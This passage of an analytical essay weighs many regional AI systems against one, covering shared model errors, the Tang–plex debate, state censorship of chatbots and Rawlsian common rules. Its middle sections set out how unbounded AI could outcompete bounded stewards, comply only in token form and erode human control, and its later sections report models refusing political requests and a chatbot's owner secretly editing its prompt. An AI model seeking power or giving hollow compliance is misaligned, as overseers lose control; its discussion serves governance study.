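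Pairs with fewer shared patterns made fewer of the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the most possible, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. When Tieman and Markou sorted the pairs by how similar their answers' meanings were, shared failure barely fell. The relationship is weak, with a correlation of about −0.2 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, so compression would be a poor way to choose a backup. But the result suggests that regions should not assume two models will fail separately just because they come from different companies or give different-sounding advice. A hospital could find out more by giving both models a few thousand of its own past cases and counting the mistakes they share.

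Correlation greatly reduces the value of extra systems. If *N* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of

*N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*

independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between copies of one model was about 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market made up of ten such copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one copy working alone. Even if regions reduced the correlation to 0.3, ten systems would be worth only 2.7 independent ones.

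Models from different companies may still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. If two people with nothing in common both give every event a 50 per cent chance, their errors match perfectly, because both are 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted.

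Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it overrated the weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A regulator who uses a foreign model to check a regional one could miss many of the mistakes that both models make. The regulator would also need some questions with answers that people have verified.

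In another simulation, 20 employers each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had instead picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole 20 per cent. But a good applicant whom most models misjudge will get few interviews, even if every employer uses a different model.

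None of these tests measures catastrophic failure. Two models that get the same chemistry question wrong won't necessarily be vulnerable to the same attack or cause blackouts at the same time. Separate systems can also protect against some failures even when they make the same mistakes. A hospital that loses access to one model, as Fable's users did in June 2026, needs only another model that still works, though to guard against misdiagnosis it needs one that gets different cases wrong.

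### Tang's local stewards

So far the separate systems have been tools, whose failures are accidents. A harder question is whether many AI systems would stay separate once some were much more capable than people and could act on their own. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, thinks they could, but plex, a pseudonymous AI safety writer, thinks that by default they would not.

Tang wants communities to have local AI stewards, which she calls *kami* after the spirits of particular places in Japanese religion. In the discussion under her September 2025 LessWrong post *plurality and 6pack care*, she explains that each steward would look after one river, city or community, with limits on its scope, its budget and how quickly it can act. A river's steward would have no authority over the neighbouring forest. Stewards with overlapping responsibilities would settle the matter between themselves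 or take it to a wider body, and none would be permanently in charge.

Nobody would give any of these systems an open-ended goal such as curing cancer. One might simulate how proteins fold, while another helped laboratories share their findings. Any cure would come from people and stewards working together. Tang thinks a steward could then become more capable without trying to control more of the world. She took the same view in a 2026 conversation on archive.tw, where she contrasted a single optimising agent with "bounded systems that are good at bridging across communities".

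Her proposal has an obvious advantage over a single global AI. If a river's steward goes wrong, it can damage the river, but the forest's steward still works. Separate regional power grids offer the same benefit, and in both cases it holds only if one failure does not spread to the others.

### Why plex expects the limits to fail

After exchanging comments, Tang and plex discussed their disagreement in October 2025. They edited the transcript together, and it appears on SayIt as *conversation with plex* (2025). In this debate, "consequentialism" means choosing actions by whether they bring about a preferred future. An unbounded system does this with no limit on how far it will go, and plex expects unbounded systems to beat bounded ones for three reasons.

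AI systems that plan ahead can use their power to get more power, so a small advantage in foresight can grow. Companies also have a reason to remove limits on AI, because an AI that can build a whole business earns more than one that needs permission at every step. And people will hand over decisions a few at a time because it is convenient. Each step may look safe, but humans could end up with little influence.

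One example in the conversation comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which enormously intelligent Minds run spaceships and treat their human passengers well. Suppose the Minds competed for power, and a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans. According to plex, each Mind would obey using as few resources as possible, because it could not use those resources to compete. Tang compared this to a rule that every good citizen must have a garden, which someone could satisfy with a few plastic plants. The other Minds might notice such token compliance, but plex argues that this would matter only if they were willing and able to punish the cheat together.

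A Mind that uses slightly fewer resources on its passengers could gain a large advantage over time. If its resources grow by 5 per cent a year while those of a more generous Mind grow by 4 per cent, it will have 2.6 times as much after 100 years and about 120 times as much after 500. But this assumes that the resources needed to care for humans grow as fast as the Mind does. If 100,000 people need the same amount every year, a Mind that has grown a thousandfold would use only a tiny share of its resources on them. The danger is greatest when humans want a fixed share of something scarce, such as land or energy, or want a say in decisions that the Minds could make faster alone.

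Tang's main hope is that humans and AI will merge into larger wholes in which the smaller parts still matter. She compares this to the mitochondrion, which supplies a cell with energy and was once a separate bacterium. Mitochondria survived, but human ones have only 37 genes left, and most of the genes that control them are now in the cell's nucleus. If people survived a merger with AI but lost control in the same way, the result would look a lot like the one plex fears.

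A better reply is to make defence easier, an approach its supporters call "d/acc", for defensive or decentralised acceleration. Tang favours this approach. One reader objected that a group that removed the limits on its AI would have a huge advantage, so bounded AIs are not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Tang accepted this for a world in which attack is easier than defence, which is the condition she wants to change. History gives her approach some support, since minor lords could defy kings while castle walls could withstand most attacks, but found it much harder once kings had good cannons.

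It isn't clear that defence can win against advanced AI. An AI that can find weaknesses in software, as Mythos 5 can, helps attackers as well as defenders. Vaccines take longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread. Tang's reply identifies a condition under which many bounded systems would be stable, but neither she nor plex has shown whether that condition will hold.

The argument from company profits is more open to doubt than plex suggests. Businesses often pay for limits, because an AI allowed to spend any amount or sign any contract can ruin its owner. Another commenter suggested that many specialised systems might also be cheaper to run than one large system that must keep updating everything it knows. These points make a world of bounded systems more likely at first. They don't help much if a single unbounded system could take over, because most companies' preference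 for limits would not stop that system.

### The dispute over Freon

Tang thinks that building unbounded AI could become as unacceptable as making Freon, a brand of refrigerant that included ozone-destroying chemicals. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out these chemicals, and manufacturers largely stopped making them. In reply, plex argued that the manufacturers already had fairly good replacements, so stopping cost them little. People have never held back a technology with anything like the economic and military importance of AI.

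Tang answered that the replacements were not ready. Companies knew of some promising chemicals but had not yet made them cheaply in large quantities, and the treaty's deadlines gave them a reason to invest. She is right that governments can ban something before a perfect substitute exists. A deadline for AI might likewise push developers to make bounded systems more useful. But plex is right about the scale, because refrigerators with a new coolant keep food just as cold, whereas a country that gave up the most capable AI might fear losing a war.

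The treaty's history shows another difference, which neither of them mentioned. Ozone-destroying gases end up in the air, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were unexpectedly rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. By contrast, plex argues that it takes much more effort to discover how unbounded an AI system is than to hide it. If so, a treaty on AI would have to depend on things inspectors can see, such as chips and data centres, even though the danger comes from a system's goals.

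### What Tang and plex agree on

Tang and plex disagree more about how to reach a good future than about what it should look like. Both want a stable arrangement that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves people plenty of freedom. Tang defends having many local stewards, but accepts that an unbounded system that nobody could punish could defeat communities that had spent their resources on caring for one another. He therefore thinks the stewards need some common protection. plex does not insist on a single ruler, and regards the Culture as a reasonably good future because its many Minds share a commitment to protecting people.

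They also agree that nobody should build much more powerful systems while today's recommendation algorithms still work against their users. Tang would begin by fixing those algorithms, then use them to help people coordinate, and only then create local stewards. She suggested that well-coordinated communities could discover that the next step can't be taken safely, and stop, which plex called a way to win.

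People still disagree about whether local limits can hold at very high levels of capability without a general theory of how to keep AI systems safe as they improve. Tang thinks moral questions are fairly easy when a system is responsible for only one small community, and that communities can settle conflicts between them at the next level up. Others worry that every community could make choices that look good locally while the whole gets worse. This happened on a small scale with the two hospitals that adopted the same AI, where each made the right choice for itself but both ended up worse off. Their mistake was harmless and easy to reverse, but a gradual loss of control to AI might be harmful and hard to reverse.

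### Concentrated power and reckless developers

Leibo and colleagues, who proposed the appropriateness framework, give another argument for having many systems. They expect some people and some AI systems to seek power, and doubt that anyone can remove that desire from all of them. They think the fundamental danger is that one of them, or a close coalition, will gain so much power that nobody else can resist. They would therefore put less effort into perfecting a single AI's motives and more into institutions that watch for attempts to dominate and can punish them.

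This argument requires power to stay divided, but the systems don't have to make different mistakes. Ten governments could run ten copies of the same model and still be able to refuse one another's orders. However, regional ownership alone cannot keep power divided. If each of ten governments controlled the only powerful AI in its own territory, no one would rule the world, but each government could become much harder for its own citizens to remove.

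Dividing power also makes protection harder to organise. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge two problems with collective action. Nobody wants to start paying for safety until others agree to join, and once a scheme exists, each member is tempted to let the others pay. A world of ten regions would face both problems whenever it tried to fund inspectors or punish a dangerous developer. A single authority could raise the money itself, but nobody else could stop it if it became the danger.

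The main objection to spreading advanced AI among many developers is that a single reckless one could cause a catastrophe. As calculated earlier, if ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing one, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. The risk can also rise when developers are careful but disagree about what is safe. Suppose a new system is too dangerous to release, and each developer who builds it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. A lone developer would release it 10 per cent of the time, but if ten developers judge independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will release it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Independent judgement helped in the hospital example by giving a second chance to spot a good surgeon, but here each additional developer adds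 another chance that the system will be released by mistake.

For a rough comparison, suppose a single controller has the same 1 per cent risk of an accident as each of the ten developers, but might also use its power to rule everyone else. If having ten developers removes that second danger completely, and the two disasters are equally bad, the single controller is safer only if its chance of abusing its power is below about 8.6 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures. Someone who worries more about governments than accidents will prefer many developers, and someone with the opposite fears will prefer one. Racing would also count against many developers, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model it can lead them to take fewer precautions.

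The number of regional systems matters less than what they can do. Separate diagnostic tools in a thousand hospitals add almost nothing to the risk of a worldwide catastrophe and protect the hospitals against a shared fault, but ten laboratories with systems that could design pathogens add a great deal to that risk. In a conversation on SayIt, Tang describes plurality as the "lateral diffusion of technical capabilities", with each community steering the tools it uses, and argues that this prepares people for the harms of advanced AI. The argument is convincing for tools that translate, detect fraud or warn of floods, but spreading tools that could help someone start a pandemic would create one of the harms people need to prepare for.

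The same general-purpose model can be both a useful backup and a danger. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it if a foreign government cuts off its other systems. But if researchers later discover that the model can help design a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off. Regions that want safe backups therefore have to find a model's dangerous abilities before its developer releases the weights, and a single developer who skips testing can release a dangerous model even if all the others are careful.

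## Who speaks for a region, and which rules everyone should share

Even if the world would be safer with AI spread among many regions, somebody in each region has to decide what its systems may say. Critics of regional AI expect a government or a majority to make that decision and use it against people who disagree. A dissident might then see control by a single foreign company as the lesser evil.

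Kai-Fu Lee told Gardels that each cultural zone will censor different things. Some person or office has to do that censoring, so there is conflict within regions as well as difference between them. When the Chinese Communist Party forbids criticism of itself, most of the people it silences are Chinese. A state that punishes blasphemy mostly punishes its own citizens, including Muslims whose beliefs differ from the official ones. The Contrarian's *What Happens When Every Nation Has Its Own AI?* objects that ministers and sovereign wealth funds, rather than citizens, are deciding AI's future. That is fair, although citizens of most countries had no say in ChatGPT's rules either.

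Lee is right that developers everywhere restrict something. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia to measure how often models refused between July and September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 1.2 per cent, while DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. The refused topics differed more than the refusal rates. DeepSeek's included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's included "political animosity".

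Some Western restrictions seem to express nobody's values. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, researchers had models answer questionnaires as various people. GPT-4, now an old model, was five times more likely to refuse to answer as a "black person" than as an "african-american person". No American tradition requires this distinction, so it was probably an accident of training.

### Chinese rules and Chinese models

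China's 2023 rules for generative AI ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. Providers of 238 services completed the registration in 2024.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from elsewhere, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions were about protests and dissidents, subjects that Chinese censors had removed from social media or Wikipedia. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five models from outside China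 refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the foreign models' range, at about 8 per cent.

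Training on censored text might partly explain why Chinese models refuse more, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Pan and Xu found that these models refused only somewhat less in English, and that the language mattered much less than where the model came from. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested that predated the rules, refused least, but its developers' academic background might also explain this. Pan and Xu say that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

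Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the plan was a peaceful campaign in support of the government.

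This last result is evidence against the view that the restrictions express Chinese culture. It is hard to think of a Chinese tradition that forbids citizens to gather peacefully in praise of their government, but a government that fears organised crowds has an obvious reason to discourage even supportive ones. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know how the pattern got into the models. They say only that it matches earlier findings on Chinese censorship of social media.

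Restrictions can also spread abroad. Liu and colleagues found the gap between China and other places even among open-weight models, so a foreign company that builds on a Chinese one may import its restrictions without noticing. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao. A travel agency in Lima could retrain its copy to answer such questions, but only if someone there noticed the problem.

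### Grok and its owner

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is the clearest example of company control. A company can change a chatbot's answers by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that companies can rewrite these instructions at any time without users seeing the change or its effects.

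According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, users discovered in February 2025 that an instruction had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Later that year, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

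The *New York Times* tested whether such changes were part of a trend. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research centre, using xAI's system prompts from different times, in effect recreating its older versions (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The owner could therefore change Grok's politics within days, but not precisely.

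Changes between releases can be harder to detect. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared the answers Grok 3 gave about abortion in February 2026 with those Grok 4.3 gave in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the first question, and no more often when the user first pressed it for one. Grok 4.3 differed in which users got an answer and in what the answer was. An auditor who counted each refusal as a neutral answer would have missed the change, because the average hardly changed. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the change. Grok was the only system in the audit whose answers about guns mirrored the user's position on abortion.

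An American who dislikes Grok can use another chatbot, but China's rules bind every public AI service in the country. Those rules are public, though, and don't change overnight because one man dislikes an answer. A government office in Nairobi that relied on Grok would be exposed to Musk's decisions, and one that relied on DeepSeek might be exposed to Beijing's. Neither example shows that the office should trust its own government instead.

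### Protecting a group or restricting its members

The Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka offers a way to tell defensible regional rules from oppressive ones. What he calls "external protections", such as language rights for French speakers in Quebec, shield a group from outsiders' decisions. "Internal restrictions" limit what the group's own members may do, as would a rule that punished those French speakers for leaving the Catholic Church. In tutor2u's summary of Kymlicka, the first are good group rights and the second are bad ones.

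Kymlicka values cultures because people need one in order to choose how to live. He therefore accepts minority rights only as far as they respect individual freedom, a condition that *The Problem with Liberalism* quotes from his work. In *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, Kymlicka adds that most minorities in Western democracies, such as the Catalans and the Québécois, are as liberal as the majority. But every culture has some illiberal elements, so even a mostly liberal group might misuse its rights.

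For AI, the distinction depends on whose freedom is restricted. When Te Hiku turned down Lionbridge's offer, the company didn't get the recordings, but Māori speakers lost no freedom. If a region's rules stopped a chatbot from explaining divorce law to wives, the wives would lose freedom, even if the region's leaders described the rule as resistance to Western values. China's restrictions on organising are internal too, because they mostly affect Chinese citizens.

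Many rules protect people from outsiders but also give their own community or government more power over them. A filter against blasphemy can stop a foreign company's chatbot from mocking the Prophet Muhammad to Muslim users, but it can also stop a young Muslim from asking about his doubts. A law that keeps medical data in the country protects patients from foreign courts but makes their records easier for the local secret police to reach. Legislators can sometimes separate the two effects, for example by forbidding a model from mocking a religion unprompted while requiring it to answer sincere questions from believers.

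A majority can also weaken a minority without restricting any individual. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, describes three ways to do this: moving settlers into the minority's territory, redrawing or weakening the districts it controls, and making the majority's language the language of public life. AI makes the language policy easier to carry out. Suppose Peru moved its pension offices and courts onto a national model that worked well only in Spanish. A Quechua speaker could still vote, publish and protest, but she would need Spanish to claim her pension. A foreign model that worked well in Quechua would serve her better than the national one.

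In *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, Carl Knight argues that strong cultural protections sometimes undermine the freedom and equality they are meant to serve. If Quechua-speaking children could use only a Quechua tutor at school, they might find it harder to get work in Lima. Offering a Spanish tutor as well would avoid this.

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) traces cultural rights in international law to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, which gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life. Communities may preserve and pass on their heritage, and individuals may express themselves through culture without discrimination. Both rights have limits. In 2007, for example, Germany's constitutional court upheld a ban on a novel because it exposed intimate details of a real woman's life. International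 law gives little support to a government that restricts its own people in the name of culture, because those people have cultural rights too.

### Switching, leaving and taking part

Letting people choose their AI system protects them from an oppressive regional one only if the government allows the alternatives and nobody else makes the choice for them. People who worry about oppressive systems often propose more choice because they expect a bad system to lose its users. But China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and a woman whose benefits have stopped cannot make the welfare office run her claim through another model.

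People also cannot choose well between rules they cannot see. Pan and Xu note that a censored chatbot usually still replies, with an apology or even a false statement, so its users may not realise that anything is missing. The users who know least about a subject are the most likely to be misled. Asking a system for a different viewpoint may not help either. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that let the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". This reasonable-sounding instruction relies on the model to judge what is non-partisan, and xAI decides how to train the model.

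Liberal philosophers usually add a right of exit, so that members can leave a group that mistreats them. Kymlicka describes a dispute about what this right requires. Chandran Kukathas thinks a legal right to leave is enough. Joseph Raz also wants members to know what the wider society offers and to have the skills to succeed in it. Susan Moller Okin argues that many women still won't be able to leave unless the state acts against the sexist customs that hold them back.

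A religious community might give its members phones with an AI system that follows its rules. Kukathas would be satisfied if the law allowed a wife to buy another phone. Raz would ask whether her school had taught her enough to use it well. Okin would also ask whether she had her own money and what would happen if her husband found the phone. Okin's account seems the most realistic, but it needs a state strong enough to intervene in families, which is the kind of state that critics of regional AI fear. Exit is also difficult for speakers of small languages. A Māori speaker who objected to Te Hiku's rules might not find another speech recogniser that worked as well for her.

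Control by communities instead of states avoids some of these dangers. Te Hiku's contributors knew the broadcaster and shared its aims, which few people could say of a ministry. But a village or a church can be harder on dissenters than a distant official, because everyone there knows who the dissenters are. If the elders write the rules for a community's care adviser, the daughters who will do the caring may have no vote, and would then need help from the state or somebody else outside the community.

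The daughters would have more influence if they took part in the design. An essay from Chatham House on AI and African values recommends this because discussions between regulators and technology companies leave out the people whom AI can hurt most. It also calls for shared ownership, since an owner may otherwise ignore participants' advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organisers left out proposals that sharply divided groups of participants. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves the most disputed defaults for somebody else to settle. If the organisers had followed the majority on those, they would have overruled the participants in the minority.

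### A few common rules, with the rest left to regions

None of these remedies protects a woman whose government and community both want to silence her. She needs a rule that neither can change, which is the best reason to prefer a middle position in which the world shares a few rules and regions decide everything else. The shared rules would limit what a local ruler can do with AI, and keeping them few would limit the power of whoever enforces them. A region could still give family duty more weight than Californians do, but its AI systems could not help anyone torture a prisoner. This position also requires much less moral agreement than a single ethics for AI would.

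In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls explained how people could share rules without sharing a morality. He described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. For example, a Christian might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless to God, a follower of Kant because people should govern their own lives, and someone else to avoid religious wars.

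Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. They tolerated each other where neither could win, and either side might have returned to persecution if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the principles even when the balance of power shifts in their favour, because their own beliefs support those principles. AI may shift the balance of power quickly, and governments that observe a common rule only because they are evenly matched may abandon it as soon as one of them builds a much better system.

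Rawls had a single democratic society in mind, but in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he turned to relations between societies. He imagined Kazanistan, a Muslim country where only Muslims can hold high office. It does not attack its neighbours, it tolerates other religions, and its rulers consult every group and answer their objections. Rawls thought liberal countries should accept Kazanistan as an equal as long as it respects a short list of human rights, including freedom from slavery and some freedom of conscience. By the same standard, Kazanistan's AI could recommend Islamic charities by default but could not help the police find converts to Christianity. Many liberals think Rawls's list is too short, since a woman with these rights might still be unable to lead her country.

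Chatham House's essay borrows the phrase "overlapping consensus" for AI. It argues that American systems emphasise individual autonomy while Chinese ones advance social control. It says European regulation also imposes foreign values on Africa, because African states may have to comply with it to sell to Europe. The essay suggests a worldwide public debate, perhaps centred in the southern hemisphere, to produce universal rules that draw on African ideas such as *ubuntu*, which values harmony, consensus and the common good.

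The essay is right that *ubuntu* deserves consideration, but the consensus it proposes differs from Rawls's. That consensus would draw its values substantially from the Global South and Europe, not just from the United States or China. If the two countries that build most of the world's leading models did not accept the result, it would be an alliance against them. The essay also refers to Africans' "own values of community", but more than a billion Africans disagree about many things. A woman in Lagos who wants privacy from her relatives may find the European rules more useful than the communal ones. The essay acknowledges that communal values have downsides but doesn't say who should correct them.

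### What the policy documents show

Whether such a consensus already exists is partly an empirical question. To study it, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), of the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, collected 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024 for *Pragmatic pluralism*. There were 72 from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, 85 from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. A language model did the first round of sorting by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped which organisations shared them. They linked an organisation to a theme if its documents mentioned the theme at least eight times.

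All four organisations share ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy, but they propose different methods. To reduce bias, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN wants safeguards when an organisation deploys a system, the African Union wants to close underlying social gaps, and the G20 wants more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can achieve the same result. They conclude that countries can cooperate without adopting identical laws.

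Their best example of why local rules matter comes from Southeast Asia, where very small businesses provide work for about 117 million people, more than formal companies do. A law that relies on employers to report how they use AI would not reach a street vendor whose loan depends on a phone app. ASEAN therefore has a practical reason to regulate differently from Europe, whatever its members think about ethics.

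In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) extends the argument to 1,041 documents by adding the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the World Trade Organization and NATO. He counts nine bodies in total but names only eight. He again finds agreement on goals such as accountability and data protection. He thinks this agreement will last because the organisations reached it separately while facing the same problems, not through a treaty that governments might abandon.

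The organisations were less separate than this suggests. Indonesia belongs to APEC, ASEAN and the G20, and the African Union joined the G20 in 2023. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD. Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance* offers another explanation for similar policies. It argues that governments learn from one another, with the World Bank playing a central part among developing countries. If that is right, some of the agreement may reflect who advises these governments.

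The studies also overstate how far the world has rejected the choice between Washington and Beijing. Turobov and colleagues say that a "global majority" with 62 per cent of the world's economic output is rejecting it. That figure is APEC's share, and APEC includes the United States and China, which together account for more than half of that share.

A more serious problem is that the researchers measured what organisations wrote, not what happened afterwards. Turobov argues that four approaches to transparency all produce AI decisions that people can examine, contest and correct. If a bank used AI to refuse a woman a loan, she would learn under ASEAN's approach that the bank had used AI. Under APEC's, human decision-makers would have the final authority, and under the African Union's, explanations would be fitted to local culture. The G20's non-binding principles would give her nothing until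 a government turned them into law. The documents cannot show whether she could contest the decision under any of the four.

Countries with similarly worded rules can also differ greatly in practice. China's 2023 rules, like many others, include commitments to protect privacy and public safety, and a comparison by theme would find plenty of overlap with Europe's. The tests of Chinese models show how much such a comparison could miss. The Brussels research centre CERRE (2026) finds the same main objectives in every jurisdiction it examined, but with different priorities and trade-offs. Governments may therefore agree that security and free speech both matter, yet disagree about almost every case in which the two conflict.

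Even the documents disagree about data. APEC and the G20 want data to flow across borders, while the African Union and ASEAN want more local control. Seven ASEAN countries also belong to APEC, so they have signed up to both approaches. Turobov and colleagues admit that no single policy could combine the two, but still call them equivalent because each suits its members' economies. That standard would make almost any two policies equivalent.

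These objections don't undermine the studies' practical advice. Turobov and colleagues expect attempts at a global treaty on AI ethics to fail, and recommend joint projects on problems like flood prediction and literacy instead. Such projects are worthwhile and might build trust between governments. They wouldn't protect dissidents, though, because two governments can share flood warnings while both use AI to find their critics.

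### Who writes the common rules, and whether they stay few

Rules proposed by one group can become everyone's standard. The OECD's AI principles were non-binding in 2019. By 2024, according to Turobov, the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline and national strategies were referring to them. He observes that each endorsed principle becomes a reference point, so anyone who later proposes an alternative has to justify it against that principle. Most African governments had no part in writing the OECD's principles, and they now have to explain any departure from them.

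Whoever supplies the technology can also set rules without a vote. If BRICS+ members adopted shared base models, as Xi Jinping has proposed, the developers' restrictions would apply to all of them by default. Companies also have a reason to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, since maintaining one version of a product costs less than maintaining twenty.

Interpretation can broaden even a short list of shared rules. China's government could apply "do not help anyone cause serious harm" to threats to social stability, which it regards as serious harm, and some Americans would apply it to hateful speech. Rules that name acts are harder to stretch than rules that name subjects or feelings. "Do not help anyone make a pathogen more contagious" leaves less room for argument than "do not endanger public health", which an official could use to ban criticism of a lockdown.

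Expanding the common rules is sometimes an improvement, however. Five years after its *Handyside* judgment let Britain follow its own moral standards, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* against a law that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland. The British government had pointed to strong local opposition to reform. The judges accepted that this opposition was genuine but decided that it could not justify the law. The ruling expanded the common rules and took some power from Northern Ireland's majority, but it also protected local people such as Jeffrey Dudgeon, the gay man from Belfast who brought the case.

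A fixed list would not have helped him, but if judges can add to it freely, regions might eventually have little left to decide. A reasonable compromise is to allow additions but make them difficult, for example by requiring support from most governments in every part of the world. This would stop Europe or the United States from adding rules alone. But it would also let governments in one part of the world block protection for a minority that many of them mistreat.

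Some common rules would reduce this danger by leaving the content of answers to each region. One could require every developer to publish its behaviour rules and report important changes to them, so that people at least knew what their system would not discuss. This would not reveal everything, since no list of instructions shows the effects of training. Governments could also agree not to punish people for using a foreign system. This would make choice and exit much more effective, but it is incompatible with China's present policy. Governments would probably have to drop the rule for China to join the agreement, and if they kept it, the agreement would not reach people in China.
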